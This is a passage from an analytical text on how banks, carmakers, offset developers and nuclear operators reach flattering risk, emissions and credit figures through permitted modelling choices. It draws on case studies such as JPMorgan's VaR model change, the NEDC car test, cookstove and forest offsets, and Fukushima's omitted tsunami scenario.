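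Disagreement between banks is not itself a sign of gaming. *Banking on Disagreement*, by Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues, examines the default probabilities that syndicate members reported to the Federal Reserve and traces differences to the banks' credit models and to their incentives or access to private information. Loans on which the banks disagreed more carried higher interest margins, even after allowing for the borrower's risk, so some of the disagreement probably reflected real uncertainty.

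Honest disagreement doesn't explain why the low estimates come from the banks that are short of capital. Plosser and Santos still found this link after allowing for each bank's usual level of PDs, so it can't be explained by some banks using methods that always give lower PDs than their rivals'. Weak banks might also be worse at modelling, and their estimates did explain less of the interest charged on loans than those of stronger banks. But poor modelling alone should produce errors in both directions.

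Banks' reported risk has also fallen broadly since they began to use their own models. Böhnke, Ongena and colleagues (2021) found in *Back to the Roots of Internal Credit Risk Models* that the average ratio of risk-weighted to total assets at 52 European banks fell from 49.8% in 2007 to 35.5% in 2019, though a bank can also lower this ratio by holding safer assets.

### Trading losses and stress tests

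Trading models are easier to check than PD models because every trading day produces a new result. If a bank's 1% VaR is accurate, its losses should exceed the figure on two or three days in a 250-day trading year. Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng (2017), in *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk*, counted these "exceptions" at large banks and found that a bank had more of them in the quarter after its equity capital fell. A drop of one standard deviation in the equity ratio went with about 1.3 extra exceptions, roughly double the average number. The effect was strongest at banks with large trading businesses and at times of stress across the financial system.

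Exceptions alone would be weak evidence of under-reporting, since almost any model based on calm years will fail in a crisis. But that kind of failure should affect strong and weak banks alike, and the extra exceptions occurred at banks that had lost capital. Those banks may also have held unusual positions that were difficult to model, so Begley and colleagues ran another test. It used a point in the Basel rules at which the expected benefit of under-reporting jumps, and the results supported the same conclusion.

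In the EU's stress tests, supervisors describe a hypothetical recession and banks use their own models to project their loan losses. *Modeling Your Stress Away* (Niepmann and Stebunovs, 2018) compared the 2014 and 2016 tests. It estimated how each year's projected losses depended on the scenario and the riskiness of the loans, in order to separate the effect of the new scenario from that of the new models. The banks whose projected losses would have risen most if they had kept their 2014 models were also the banks whose model changes reduced projected losses the most.

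Banks regularly improve their models, and a better model can give a lower loss. But greater accuracy alone would not obviously explain why the biggest reductions went to the banks that the new scenario hit hardest. The method could produce some of this pattern. If the researchers' estimate of a bank's 2014 model overstates the model's sensitivity to a recession, the bank will appear both to face a large increase under the new scenario and to have benefited greatly from changing its model. Niepmann and Stebunovs' result is therefore suggestive, but it is less direct evidence than two banks' estimates for the same borrower.

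### JPMorgan's new model

These studies infer motives from patterns across many banks. For JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, investigators could also read the bank's emails. In 2012 the bank lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. Its Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested the bank's surplus deposits, made the trades. The press called Bruno Iksil, one of its London traders, the "London Whale" because his positions were so large.

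In January 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) exceeded its value-at-risk (VaR) limit and helped push the bank over its own limit of $125 million. VaR here is the loss that JPMorgan expected to exceed on 5% of days. At the end of the month, the CIO switched to a new VaR model, which cut its VaR from $132 million to $66 million. The switch ended the breach without the CIO selling the positions, and its traders made them much larger over the following weeks.

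Banks are allowed to replace their models. CIO staff believed that the old model overstated the risk, and the bank's model reviewers approved the new one. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, concluded that the CIO had rushed the new model through to get back under its limit, which would make this a case of selective choice. On 10 May 2012 JPMorgan announced that it had gone back to the old model. It revised the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter to $129 million, from the $67 million it had reported a month earlier.

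The new model also contained mistakes. The bank's own task force reported in January 2013 that staff ran the model through a series of spreadsheets and copied data between them by hand. One formula was supposed to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the formula would give 10/210, or 4.8%, instead of 10/105, or 9.5%. The task force thought this had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR, but it could not tell by how much or whether the error affected every position. So nobody can say how much of the fall from $132 million to $66 million came from the new method and how much from the errors.

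The allegation that traders hid their losses is a separate matter from the VaR model. The CIO had to value its positions every day, and many had no single market price, only a range between what dealers would pay and what they would charge. The usual practice was to take the midpoint, but as losses grew in early 2012, the traders moved towards the favourable end. A value inside the range can be a permitted assumption if the trader honestly thinks it is fair. At the end of March, the bank's valuation team accepted nearly all of the traders' values. In July, after reviewing emails and recorded calls, JPMorgan said it had lost confidence in the integrity of those values and reduced its first-quarter profit by $459 million.

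In September 2013 the bank agreed to pay about $920 million to US and British regulators, and admitted breaking US securities laws. Prosecutors in New York had charged two of Iksil's colleagues, Javier Martin-Artajo and Julien Grout, with falsifying the values to conceal losses. They dropped the charges in 2017, saying they could no longer rely on Iksil's testimony, so no jury decided whether the two men believed the prices they used.

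## How do permitted factors flatter emissions and offset figures?

Banks estimate their own probabilities of default, but carmakers and offset developers often have less to estimate because a regulator, a UN body or a credit registry has already written a test procedure or a default value into the rules. Much of the bias in their figures comes from whoever wrote those rules, but they can still get a flattering number by using every allowance in the procedure, taking the most generous default, or choosing products and projects that a default happens to favour.

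### The old European car test

Until 2017, a new car's official CO2 figure in the EU came from the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC). The EU and the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) wrote the test into their vehicle rules and last amended it in the 1990s. A driver ran the car on rollers in a laboratory for about 20 minutes, following a fixed pattern of gentle accelerations and steady speeds, while the lab collected the exhaust.

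A car on rollers doesn't push through the air, so the rollers have to imitate the resistance it would meet on a road, known as the road load. To measure it, the carmaker drives the car up to, say, 130 km/h on a test track, puts it into neutral and records how long it takes to slow down. The longer this takes, the lower the resistance, and the laboratory sets the rollers accordingly. If the track test understates the resistance, the engine burns too little fuel in every later test that uses the same settings.

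The rules gave carmakers several kinds of freedom:

- Vehicle preparation. The rules didn't expressly forbid modified test cars. Citing media and industry accounts, Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies*, describe carmakers taping over the seams in the bodywork, removing side mirrors and over-inflating tyres.
- Track conditions. TNO (2012), a Dutch research organisation, thought that carmakers had probably also used hard tyres with little tread, low-friction wheel bearings, and test tracks with a favourable surface or slope.
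- Battery charge. A carmaker could start the test with a full battery and let it run down, which spared the engine the work of recharging it. The NEDC had no correction for this.
- Rounding of weight. The rollers simulated the car's weight in steps of about 110 kg. A car of 1,305 kg ran as if it weighed 1,250 kg, and a car of 1,306 kg ran as if it weighed 1,360 kg, so leaving out one small accessory could take 110 kg off the test weight.
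- Declared value. The authority accepted the carmaker's declared CO2 figure as long as the measured one was no more than 4% higher.

Small allowances compound when a carmaker uses more than one. *Official vs. real-world road-load parameters in EU vehicle efficiency testing* (2016), from the non-profit research group ICCT (International Council on Clean Transportation), compared official road loads with independent measurements for 19 car models. The independent figure was higher for all 19, and using it raised the CO2 figure by 0.7% to 14.5%, with an average of 7.2%. If a car would emit 130 g/km with realistic settings, the average road-load effect lowers the figure to 121 g/km. A carmaker that then uses the full 4% allowance can declare 117 g/km without a false reading at either step.

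The bank in the invented example had to run many versions to find one that gave a low figure. A carmaker knows beforehand which way each allowance pushes the result, so it can get a low figure in a single test.

Better instruments probably wouldn't have closed the gap in road loads. For models sold in both the EU and the United States, the ICCT also checked the road loads that carmakers had reported in the United States, and the average effect on CO2 was only 1.8%. The US Environmental Protection Agency publishes the official values, retests some cars and has imposed large fines. In the EU the results were confidential, and when the ICCT asked six national authorities for them, only the German and French ones supplied any.

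TNO found larger differences in a separate report from the same year as its list of likely methods. Realistic road loads were on average 37% higher than the official settings, and cars tested with them emitted 23% more CO2 than their makers had declared. The 23% isn't comparable with the ICCT's 7.2%, because it also includes whatever the carmaker gained from the battery, the declared value and the other allowances.

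### The gap between laboratory and road

Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, collected fuel records for about 1.3 million cars from 15 sources in eight countries. Cars from 2001 emitted about 8% more CO2 on the road than their official figures, and cars from 2017 emitted 39% more. Over those years the average official figure fell 30%, from 170 to 119 g/km, while the estimated on-road figure fell about 10%, from 182 to 163 g/km.

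Some of the gap isn't caused by gaming. Drivers use air conditioning, which stays off in the laboratory, and stop-start systems save more fuel on the test cycle than in ordinary traffic. But Tietge and colleagues found that driving style and biofuels couldn't account for the gap's growth, and that the gap typically jumped when a carmaker launched a new generation of a model. They cite one study that attributes more than a third of the gap to road loads and another that attributes more than half to laboratory tolerances and flexibilities. The two studies may define their categories differently, so adding the shares together would be unwise.

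The best evidence of motive is that the gap between rated and actual fuel consumption widened after policy began to depend on the rating. Reynaert and Sallee measured the gap using fuel-card records from more than 250,000 drivers in the Netherlands. Before 2007, no European policy depended directly on the rating, and the gap was small and fairly stable. The EU then announced a binding CO2 standard, and several countries began to tax cars by their official emissions. If carmakers had left their fleets unchanged, they would have faced an average fine of €1,250 per car. For cars of the 2014 model year the gap exceeded 50%, and Reynaert and Sallee estimate that about 65% of the apparent improvement since the policy began was false.

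Most of these drivers had company cars and didn't pay for their own fuel, which may make the gap larger than it was for private owners. That doesn't explain why the gap grew, since the same was true before 2007. Carmakers adopted new technology in response to the standard, and some of it works better in a laboratory than on a road, so not all of the "false" improvement came from tricks with tape and tyres.

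Reynaert and Sallee also studied who gained from gaming. Honest compliance would have cost carmakers more, and they would have passed some of that cost on to buyers or steered them towards cars they liked less. Gaming kept prices down, but the wrong fuel figures sometimes led buyers to choose the wrong car. In simulations of the European market, the price effect was about ten times as large as the loss from bad choices, so buyers gained overall even when misled.

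That result compares gaming with honest compliance under a strict standard, and it leaves out the effect on the climate. Reynaert and Sallee value the missing emission cuts at $1.2 billion a year across Europe from 2010 to 2014, at $40 per ton of carbon. Governments also lost revenue, because many of them based car taxes on the official emissions figure.

The EU began to replace the NEDC in September 2017 with the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP), which a UNECE working group had designed. It has a more realistic cycle and fewer loose definitions. According to the Scientific Advice Mechanism's *Closing the gap between light-duty vehicle real-world CO2 emissions and laboratory testing* (2016), one estimate was that the new procedure might halve the gap. (The mechanism provides the European Commission with independent scientific advice.)

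Every test needs tolerances, because no driver follows a speed curve exactly. Regulations from the European Union (2017) said that carmakers must not use the tolerances to lower CO2 values artificially. A later one, from the European Union (2018), said more broadly that nobody should exploit them to obtain "different" results. The broader wording was sensible, because by 2018 the Commission had seen signs that some carmakers were declaring higher figures on the new test than they had measured. Those figures would help set the starting point for later targets, so these carmakers had a reason to raise them and seem to have used the same freedom to do so.

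### Plug-in hybrids and the utility factor

A plug-in hybrid has a battery that the owner can charge from the mains and a combustion engine for when the battery runs down. Its emissions depend mostly on how often the owner charges it, which a laboratory can't observe. The rules therefore assume a share of electric driving, called the utility factor (UF), and combine two laboratory results:

official CO2 = UF × C₁ + (1 − UF) × C₂

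Here C₁ is the car's emissions while it is using up the battery, and C₂ is its emissions once the battery is empty and the engine supplies most of the power. The UF comes from a curve in the WLTP, which UNECE developed and the EU adopted, so carmakers don't choose it. The UF rises with the car's electric range. The curve also contains a scaling factor, in kilometres. Plötz, Gnann and colleagues (2025) explain in *Regulatory adjustments needed for plug-in hybrid vehicles in Europe* that a higher scaling factor means a lower assumed electric share for the same range.

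A hypothetical car has an electric range of 60 km and emits nothing while using its battery and 150 g/km afterwards. If its owners actually drive it electrically for 30% of the distance, it emits 105 g/km on the road. The table's three scaling factors are the original and the EU's two successive corrections.

| Scaling factor | Assumed electric share | Official CO2 | On-road CO2 as a multiple of official |
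|---|---|---|---|
| 800 km | 80% | 30 g/km | 3.5 |
| 2,200 km | 49% | 76 g/km | 1.4 |
| 4,260 km | 30% | 105 g/km | 1.0 |

The car and its owners are the same in every row. The carmaker can change one thing, the size of the battery. Under the original curve, extending the range to 90 km raises the assumed share to 89% and cuts the official figure to 17 g/km. If owners charge no more often than before, on-road emissions might barely change, leaving them about six times the official figure.

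Since 2021, new cars in the EU have had to carry meters that record the fuel they burn and the distance they travel, according to the European Environment Agency. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values*, analysed the readings from about 8 million cars. Cars with combustion engines, including hybrids that don't plug in, emitted 18% more than their official figures if first registered in 2021 and 19% more if first registered in 2023. For plug-in hybrids, the excess was 265% for cars first registered in 2021, 323% for 2022 and 401% for 2023.

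Díaz and colleagues calculated these percentages by averaging the gaps for individual cars, so a car with a tiny official figure raises the average a lot. Their plug-in estimates are somewhat higher than those of the Commission's own researchers, who used a different method. The 2023 group covers only 16% of the plug-in hybrids registered that year, and expensive models may be over-represented because they are more likely to send data to the manufacturer. Even allowing for these limitations, the fivefold difference would remain large. Plötz and colleagues, using the same kind of meter data, found that owners drove electrically for only about 27% to 31% of the distance.

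The error affects more than plug-in hybrids because the EU regulates the average emissions of all the cars a carmaker sells. A plug-in hybrid rated at 30 g/km lets the carmaker sell several heavier petrol cars and still meet its limit. Díaz and colleagues report that official average emissions of new cars fell by 28% between 2018 and 2023, but they estimate that real emissions fell by 15%. Excluding zero-emission cars, the official average fell by 16% and the real one by only 1%.

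An earlier Commission draft of the corrections to the utility factor would have left a large gap until late in the decade. In *Making PHEVs count*, the campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) calls the revised version an improvement that still leaves a difference of 25 g/km until 2027. The first correction took effect for newly launched models in January 2025, and carmakers had until the end of that year to retest the rest of their ranges, according to Autocar's *UK PHEVs set to avoid Europe-wide CO2 rises*. The British government planned to shield owners from the resulting tax increases.

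In mid-2026 the second correction was still due in 2027, but the European carmakers' association, ACEA, wanted it cancelled, according to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*. The industry argues that it needs stable rules while the technology matures. The correction has mattered more since December 2025, when the Commission proposed lowering the 2035 target from a 100% reduction in emissions to 90%, which would let carmakers go on selling plug-in hybrids. The carmakers are openly asking regulators to keep a default that is now widely known to be too generous, whereas the waves at Hamaoka were undisclosed.

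### Cookstove credits

Developers of cookstove projects work with several defaults at once. In simplified form, the number of credits that a stove earns each year, at one per tonne of CO2 avoided, is

credits = F × u × f × E

F is the wood the stove would save in a year if the household used it for all its cooking. The household achieves only a share of that saving, u, because some stoves break and many families also keep using their old one. The third factor, f, is the fraction of non-renewable biomass, meaning the share of the wood that doesn't grow back. Saving wood that does grow back earns no credit, because the new growth takes the carbon out of the air again. E is the CO2 from burning a tonne of wood, about 1.75 tonnes under a standard default.

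If the best estimates are 1.5 tonnes of wood saved, 60% use and 30% of the wood not regrown, the stove earns 1.5 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 1.75, or about 0.47 credits a year. Raising each of the first three factors by a third, to 2 tonnes, 80% and 40%, increases this to 1.12 credits, almost 2.4 times as many. A reviewer who checks the higher figures one by one might still find each of them reasonable.

The developer can gain most from f, because its defaults have varied far more than that. The board of the UN's Clean Development Mechanism, an offset scheme under the Kyoto Protocol, approved national defaults that were often above 80%, so a developer could use a high value without inventing it. Independent estimates of the global average were nearer 30%. With f at 90% and the other two raised figures, the stove earns 2.52 credits, more than five times the best estimate.

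*Pervasive over-crediting from cookstove offset methodologies* (Gill-Wiehl, Kammen and Haya, 2024) compares five crediting methods from the Clean Development Mechanism and the Gold Standard registry with published research and its own analysis. It estimates that the projects in its sample received 9.2 times as many credits as they should have. The fraction of non-renewable biomass was the most important source of error. Developers also overestimated how many households adopted and used the new stoves, and underestimated how much those households kept using their old ones.

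Smaller errors in several factors can multiply into a ninefold error. If f is three times too high and three other factors are each 45% too high, the result is about nine times too high. The one method that meters fuel use directly over-credited by a factor of only 1.5, which suggests that much of the problem lies in quantities that developers estimate but could measure.

The 9.2 is itself a product of uncertain factors, and the critics' choices multiply just as the developers' do. If the true values of three factors were each 20% higher than Gill-Wiehl and colleagues assumed, the over-crediting would fall from 9.2 times to about 5.3. That is a large change in the estimate, though it would still leave more than four credits in five without any real reduction behind them. Their comparison also can't show whether a developer picked a generous value because of the result or simply used the one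 in the rulebook. (The C-Quest case is different, because prosecutors there allege altered survey data.)

Some objections concern the remedy more than the estimate. In *Excluding poorest is not the answer to over-crediting in the cookstoves sector*, Roth, Masera and colleagues welcome scrutiny of the credits but fear the response will shut out the poorest households. Roth and two of the other three authors work for stove businesses or consultancies, so they have a stake in the answer, but their worry is reasonable. The cleanest stoves burn gas or run on electricity, and many families can't afford the fuel. A cheap wood stove may deserve few carbon credits but still spare a family some smoke and hours of gathering wood.

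### California's regional averages

California limits the emissions of large companies and lets them meet a small part of their obligation with offsets, including credits from forest owners who store more carbon than they otherwise would. The state's regulator, the California Air Resources Board, adapted its rules for forest projects from a non-profit registry's protocol.

The owner receives a large batch of credits when the forest joins. CarbonPlan, a non-profit research group, explains that these upfront credits are the difference between the carbon in the forest at that point and a baseline, the average amount that would remain under a typical pattern of harvesting. The owner models the baseline, but the board doesn't let it fall below "common practice", the average carbon stock of supposedly similar forests in the region. Upfront credits make up more than half of the state's offset programme.

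A baseline floor set at the regional average stops owners from claiming that they would have felled every tree. But it ignores differences between forest types, so an owner can exploit it by choosing which land to enrol. Suppose half of a region's forest is dry and holds 60 tonnes of CO2 per acre, and half is wet and holds 140. The regional average is 100. The owner of 10,000 acres of ordinary wet forest can claim that logging would have brought the land down to that average without the project, and collect 40 × 10,000 = 400,000 credits. If the floor were the wet-forest average of 140, the owner would receive none.

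The errors would cancel out if every owner in the region had to take part and those below the average had to buy credits. But participation is voluntary, and the owners of dry forest stay away. Of 74 forest offset projects, 72 started with more carbon than the common-practice level.

CarbonPlan's researchers and their academic colleagues re-estimated the averages in 2022, using forest-inventory data to compare each project with forests that had a similar mix of trees. They concluded that the programme had issued 30.0 million credits too many, worth about $410 million. That was 29.4% of the credits they analysed, with a 90% confidence interval of 20.1% to 37.8%. They blamed the design of the programme and didn't accuse the owners of breaking its rules.

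The Air Resources Board disputed the finding and stood by its protocol, which it had adopted after public consultation. In 2015 a California appeals court upheld the board's use of standard rules in place of a judgement about each project, in a case brought by environmental groups. Standard rules are cheap to apply and leave an owner less room to invent a story about what would have happened. But the court decided whether the board could lawfully use them, and a lawful average can still be too coarse.

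The 29.4% may well understate the problem, since it covers only the error in the averages. Even with perfect averages, an owner who already stores more carbon than the neighbours and has no plans to cut trees could earn credits without changing anything. REDD-Monitor's *California's lenient leakage accounting means that emissions reductions from forest offsets* (2019) described this weakness earlier, noting that California assumes the programme is the reason that participating owners manage their forests sustainably. Finer averages can still reduce the error that CarbonPlan measured. The Environmental Defense Fund's *New Research Shows Opportunity to Improve California Forest Carbon Market* describes a later study, led by Nina Randazzo of that advocacy group, which proposed a baseline reflecting the species in each forest.

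### The years behind a deforestation forecast

Many projects that sell credits for preventing deforestation have based their forecasts on the average loss over a historical reference period. Suppose a region lost 0.5% of its forest in each of the past ten years, but 2% in each of the three years before that, during a boom in cattle ranching. A ten-year period gives a forecast of 0.5% a year, and a 13-year period gives 0.85%. For a project of 100,000 hectares with 400 tonnes of CO2 per hectare, the longer period adds about 138,000 credits a year, even if the project changes nothing and the forest keeps shrinking at 0.5%. Offset developers therefore gain by including bad years, unlike banks, which gain by leaving them out. Verra, which runs the largest voluntary registry, approved several methods with different rules about the reference period, so a developer could choose the method as well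 as the years its rules allowed. A long period isn't wrong in itself, since ranching booms do return.

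## What happens when nuclear safety analyses leave scenarios out?

When a nuclear operator leaves an event out of its safety analysis, that event adds nothing to the estimated risk, however dangerous it is. By contrast, an offset developer who shortens the reference period still forecasts some deforestation.

A plant must withstand a set of design-basis events, such as the ground motion that Chubu had to calculate for Hamaoka. Engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which US regulators took up in the 1970s, to estimate how often a reactor might still suffer a serious accident.

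### Adding up the ways a reactor can fail

The engineers first list initiating events, the mishaps that could start an accident, and estimate how often each one happens. For each event they draw an event tree, which splits into a success branch and a failure branch at every safety system the plant would then need. Every path ends with either a cooled core or a damaged one.

Engineers use a fault tree to estimate the probability at each branch. They start from a failure, such as "no emergency power", and work back to the combinations of smaller faults that could cause it. They multiply the probabilities of independent faults that must occur together, and add the probabilities of faults that could each cause the failure alone (a good approximation when the probabilities are small).

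Suppose a plant loses power from the grid 0.03 times a year. It has two diesel generators, each with a 2% chance of failing to start. If the failures were independent, both would fail 0.04% of the time. But the generators share a fuel supply and a maintenance crew, so the fault tree adds 0.1% for a common cause, for a total of 0.14%. The plant then relies on a steam-driven pump to cool the core until power returns, and the pump has a 5% chance of failing. The core would be damaged 0.03 × 0.0014 × 0.05 times a year, or 2.1 times in a million years.

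Repeating this for every event on the list gives the core-damage frequency:

core-damage frequency = Σ fᵢ × pᵢ

Here fᵢ is how often event i happens and pᵢ is the chance that it leads to core damage. With invented numbers, the sum might look like this:

| Initiating event | Times per year | Chance of core damage | Core damage per million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of grid power | 0.03 | 0.00007 | 2.1 |
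| Burst coolant pipe | 0.0005 | 0.001 | 0.5 |
| Loss of normal cooling | 0.1 | 0.000004 | 0.4 |
| Total of listed events | | | 3.0 |
| Flood over the sea wall (not listed) | 0.001 | 0.5 | 500 |

Without the flood, the operator would report core damage once in about 330,000 years. Including it raises the frequency nearly 170-fold, to once in about 2,000 years. The flood matters so much because it disables both generators and the electrical equipment at once, so calculations that treat their failures as independent no longer apply.

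Engineers can't list everything, and they can reasonably drop events that would add almost nothing to the total. The uncertainty range they put around the result usually reflects only doubts about the numbers in the listed rows. In this example, a range of 1 to 10 per million years would still be wrong by a factor of 50.

### The wave source that wasn't there

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) owned Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear plant on Japan's north-east coast. The plant's first four reactors stood about 10 metres above sea level. According to a Nuclear Engineering International timeline, TEPCO set the tsunami defences at 3.1 metres when it ordered the first reactor in 1966, basing that height on the wave from a 1960 earthquake in Chile.

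In February 2002, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* gave the industry a standard procedure. Engineers took a set of wave sources, which are models of how the sea floor moves in an earthquake, varied details such as the position and slope of the fault, and designed for the highest resulting wave. But the set contained no source for a large tsunami on the stretch of the Japan Trench off Fukushima, because the historical record showed no such tsunami there. TEPCO applied the method and raised its design level to between 5.4 and 5.7 metres.

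On 31 July 2002 a government earthquake panel forecast that a tsunami earthquake, one that raises an unusually large wave for its shaking, could strike anywhere along the trench from northern Sanriku to Boso, including off Fukushima. The panel put the chance within 30 years at about 20% for the whole zone and about 6% for any particular section, which corresponds to roughly one such earthquake every 530 years in that section. It rated its confidence in this part of the forecast as fairly low.

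In 2008 TEPCO tested what the forecast would mean for its plants. Its engineers took a model of the 1896 Meiji-Sanriku earthquake, which had struck farther north, and moved it to the sea off Fukushima. The simulated waves were 8.4 to 15.7 metres high, Japan Press Weekly (2011) reported after TEPCO published the figures. On 31 July 2008 Sakae Muto, then deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to ask the Society of Civil Engineers to study the wave source further. TEPCO built no new defences in the meantime.

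TEPCO also had evidence of the Jogan tsunami of 869. In June 2009 the geologist Yukinobu Okamura asked at a meeting of a government safety panel why its review of the plant had ignored Jogan. TEPCO surveyed the coast for sand left by the wave, and TEPCO (2011) says it found none in southern Fukushima Prefecture. The company gave the regulator its higher tsunami estimates on 7 March 2011. Four days later a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a wave of about 14 to 15 metres over the site, the emergency power failed and three reactor cores melted.

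### TEPCO's defence and the courts

TEPCO said in its defence that it had run the 2008 calculation voluntarily, under severe conditions and "without reasonable wave source models", according to Nuclear Engineering International's *TEPCO rebuts media reports about 2008 tsunami predictions*. The company had followed the accepted method, and the historical record contained no tsunami of that kind originating off Fukushima. The Society of Civil Engineers, which had written the method, later acknowledged that its engineers and researchers had been unable to estimate the scale of the 2011 event.

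That defence explains why TEPCO doubted the forecast. But doubt was a reason to give the source a low weight, and TEPCO gave it a weight of zero by leaving it out. If one in five of the earthquakes that the panel expected once every 530 years would have caused core damage at the plant, they would add about 4 chances in 10,000 of core damage a year. Someone who gave the panel only one chance in four of being right would still get about 1 in 10,000 a year, which the safety advisers of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) suggest as an upper limit for the whole core-damage frequency of an existing reactor.

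A commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima disaster was man-made, and that TEPCO and its regulators had known of the tsunami risk and failed to act. It also criticised the 2002 method, because the power companies had paid for the research behind it and their employees had helped write it. The IAEA reported in 2015 that TEPCO had taken no interim measures after seeing the higher estimates, and that the regulator had not made the company act promptly on them.

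The courts have disagreed about who, if anyone, was legally at fault. In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted Muto and two other former executives of professional negligence because it did not think the forecast was reliable enough to oblige them to shut the plant down. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Muto and one colleague in March 2025 (the third man had died). But in a shareholders' lawsuit in 2022, different judges at the Tokyo District Court found the forecast credible and ordered four former executives to pay the company about ¥13 trillion. They thought it was reasonable for TEPCO to consult the Society of Civil Engineers, but not to leave the plant unprotected while it waited. The Tokyo High Court overturned that judgment in June 2025.

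Evacuees also sued the government for failing to order better defences. In June 2022 the Supreme Court rejected their claim by three votes to one. The majority thought that a sea wall designed for the 2008 estimate would probably not have stopped the actual wave, which was much larger and came from a different direction. So including the missing scenario in the safety analysis might not have saved the plant, although the judges who ruled in the shareholders' case in 2022 thought that watertight doors and rooms could have.

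TEPCO's exclusion began as a permitted assumption that the whole industry shared, so there is little reason to call it selective in 2002. After 2008 the company knew that the exclusion lowered its tsunami estimate by about 10 metres, and it kept that figure from the regulator for nearly three years. This is much closer to selective choice, even if Muto sincerely wanted better evidence.

### A clean-up bill with no source

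An operator can also leave out part of what an accident would cost. Entergy owned two reactors at Indian Point, about 35 miles north of Manhattan, and in 2007 it applied to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to renew their licences for 20 years. It had to submit an analysis that compared the price of possible safety improvements with the harm they would prevent. In simplified form,

yearly benefit = reduction in accident frequency × cost of the accident

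If the analysis halves the cost of an accident, every improvement looks half as valuable.

Entergy calculated the cost with an NRC computer program that predicts where radioactive fallout will land. For cleanup time and expense, the company used default values from the early 1990s, adjusted for inflation. New York's attorney general objected that these did not account for what had happened in Japan, and his team traced the cost figures to an unpublished 1984 report. Lyman (2016) writes in *Indian Point and a Victory for Sound Science at the NRC* that neither Entergy nor the NRC's staff could find the report. Lyman worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticises the NRC.

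New York offered alternative cost figures, drawn from four approaches. The other side argued that none of them was suitable and that the default clean-up times had an established technical basis. In 2013 the NRC's licensing board accepted the defaults. On 4 May 2016 the commissioners reversed that part of its decision in order CLI-16-07, because nobody had produced evidence that the values were technically valid.

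According to Lyman, every other applicant had used the same defaults, so Entergy doesn't seem to have chosen them selectively. The defaults stayed in use for so long because no party before New York had asked where they came from. A figure from the 1980s might have suited a rural site, but Entergy projected that about 19 million people would live within 50 miles of Indian Point by 2035, according to the attorney general's statement in Long Island Exchange's *A.G. Schneiderman Applauds Major Decision by Federal NRC Commissioners*.

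The order called for new runs with the highest values the program would accept, a year for heavy decontamination and a cost of $100,000 per person. Entergy's *Updated Response to Request for Additional Information* (2017) reports that none of the runs made any further improvement worth its cost. By then Entergy had agreed with New York to close the plant early, so it counted 11 years of benefits for one reactor and 10 for the other instead of 20. At a discount rate of 7%, this alone would cut the value of an improvement by about 30%, so the result can't show whether the clean-up values would have mattered over the original 20 years.

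A year was not a worst case either. Lyman, Schoeppner and von Hippel (2017) pointed out in *Science* that some Fukushima evacuees were only beginning to return six years after the accident. The program could not represent a clean-up that long, so even the test of the assumption had to assume a shorter one.

Entergy also volunteered runs in which radioactive particles settled at 0.003 metres per second instead of 0.010, citing newer NRC research. The slower speed may well be more accurate, but particles that settle more slowly travel farther, and Entergy's analysis counted damage only within 50 miles of the plant. The agreement to close Indian Point ended the litigation in 2017, so no tribunal decided which values suited New York.

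### Where the regulator stopped counting

The NRC used the same 50-mile limit in its own analysis. Reactors store their used fuel in pools of water, which US operators pack densely to save money. If a pool lost its water, the fuel could catch fire. After Fukushima, the NRC considered making operators move fuel that had cooled for more than five years into dry casks, which would cost the industry about $5 billion.

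In its technical study, the NRC estimated that a fire in a densely packed pool at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania would force 4.1 million people to leave an area of 24,500 km². Both figures were 50 times those for a pool with less fuel. The cost-benefit analysis counted damage only within 50 miles of the plant, an area of about 20,300 km². Even if the fallout had filled that circle, the analysis would have left out some of the contaminated land.

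The analysis also assumed that nearly everyone could go home within a year, used looser radiation limits for relocation than the US Environmental Protection Agency recommends, and left out terrorist attacks because nobody could put a probability on them. Lyman and colleagues objected to these choices and argue that correcting them would have made the benefits larger than the costs. The abstract of *Economic Losses From a Fire in a Dense-Packed U.S. Spent Fuel Pool* (von Hippel and Schoeppner, 2017) puts the avoided losses from a fire at about $2 trillion once the analysis includes land beyond 50 miles and changes several other assumptions.

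A rough calculation suggests that whether the casks are worth buying depends heavily on the damage estimate. There are about 90 densely packed pools, so the casks cost about $55 million per pool. The NRC put the chance of a large fire at about 4 in a million per pool per year. If the casks prevent the losses for 20 years, discounted at 7%, the benefits exceed the costs when a fire would do at least $1.3 trillion of avoidable damage. At $2 trillion, the benefit is about $86 million per pool.

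But the NRC's own estimates of the probability of a fire ranged from 0.7 to 30 in a million. With the same $2 trillion, the benefit could be anywhere from $15 million to about $650 million. Counting the land beyond 50 miles removes a clear bias, but it doesn't settle the question because the chance of a fire is so uncertain.

As Lyman and colleagues describe it, the NRC answered that an improvement must be "substantial" to justify a new requirement, even if its benefits exceed its costs. The NRC judged this by the health risk to individuals living near a plant, and assumed that those people would leave quickly and come back only after a clean-up. The critics calculate that, under this assumption, the test would allow a pool fire somewhere in the United States almost every four years. Although the test protects each neighbour from radiation, it doesn't limit how many people lose their homes.

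Using a fixed distance makes studies comparable and avoids relying on fallout forecasts farther from the plant, where they are less reliable. But as with the tsunami, poor knowledge of the damage at 60 miles is a reason to use a wide range of estimates there, and zero is about the least plausible of them.

Unlike TEPCO, the NRC does not need to win a licence. Lyman and colleagues blame pressure from the industry and Congress. They cite the former senator Pete Domenici, who described threatening to cut the agency's budget by a third to curb its regulation. That is the critics' account, but an outside reviewer would have found the 50-mile limit whatever the reason for it.

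### Can anyone know that a reactor is so safe?

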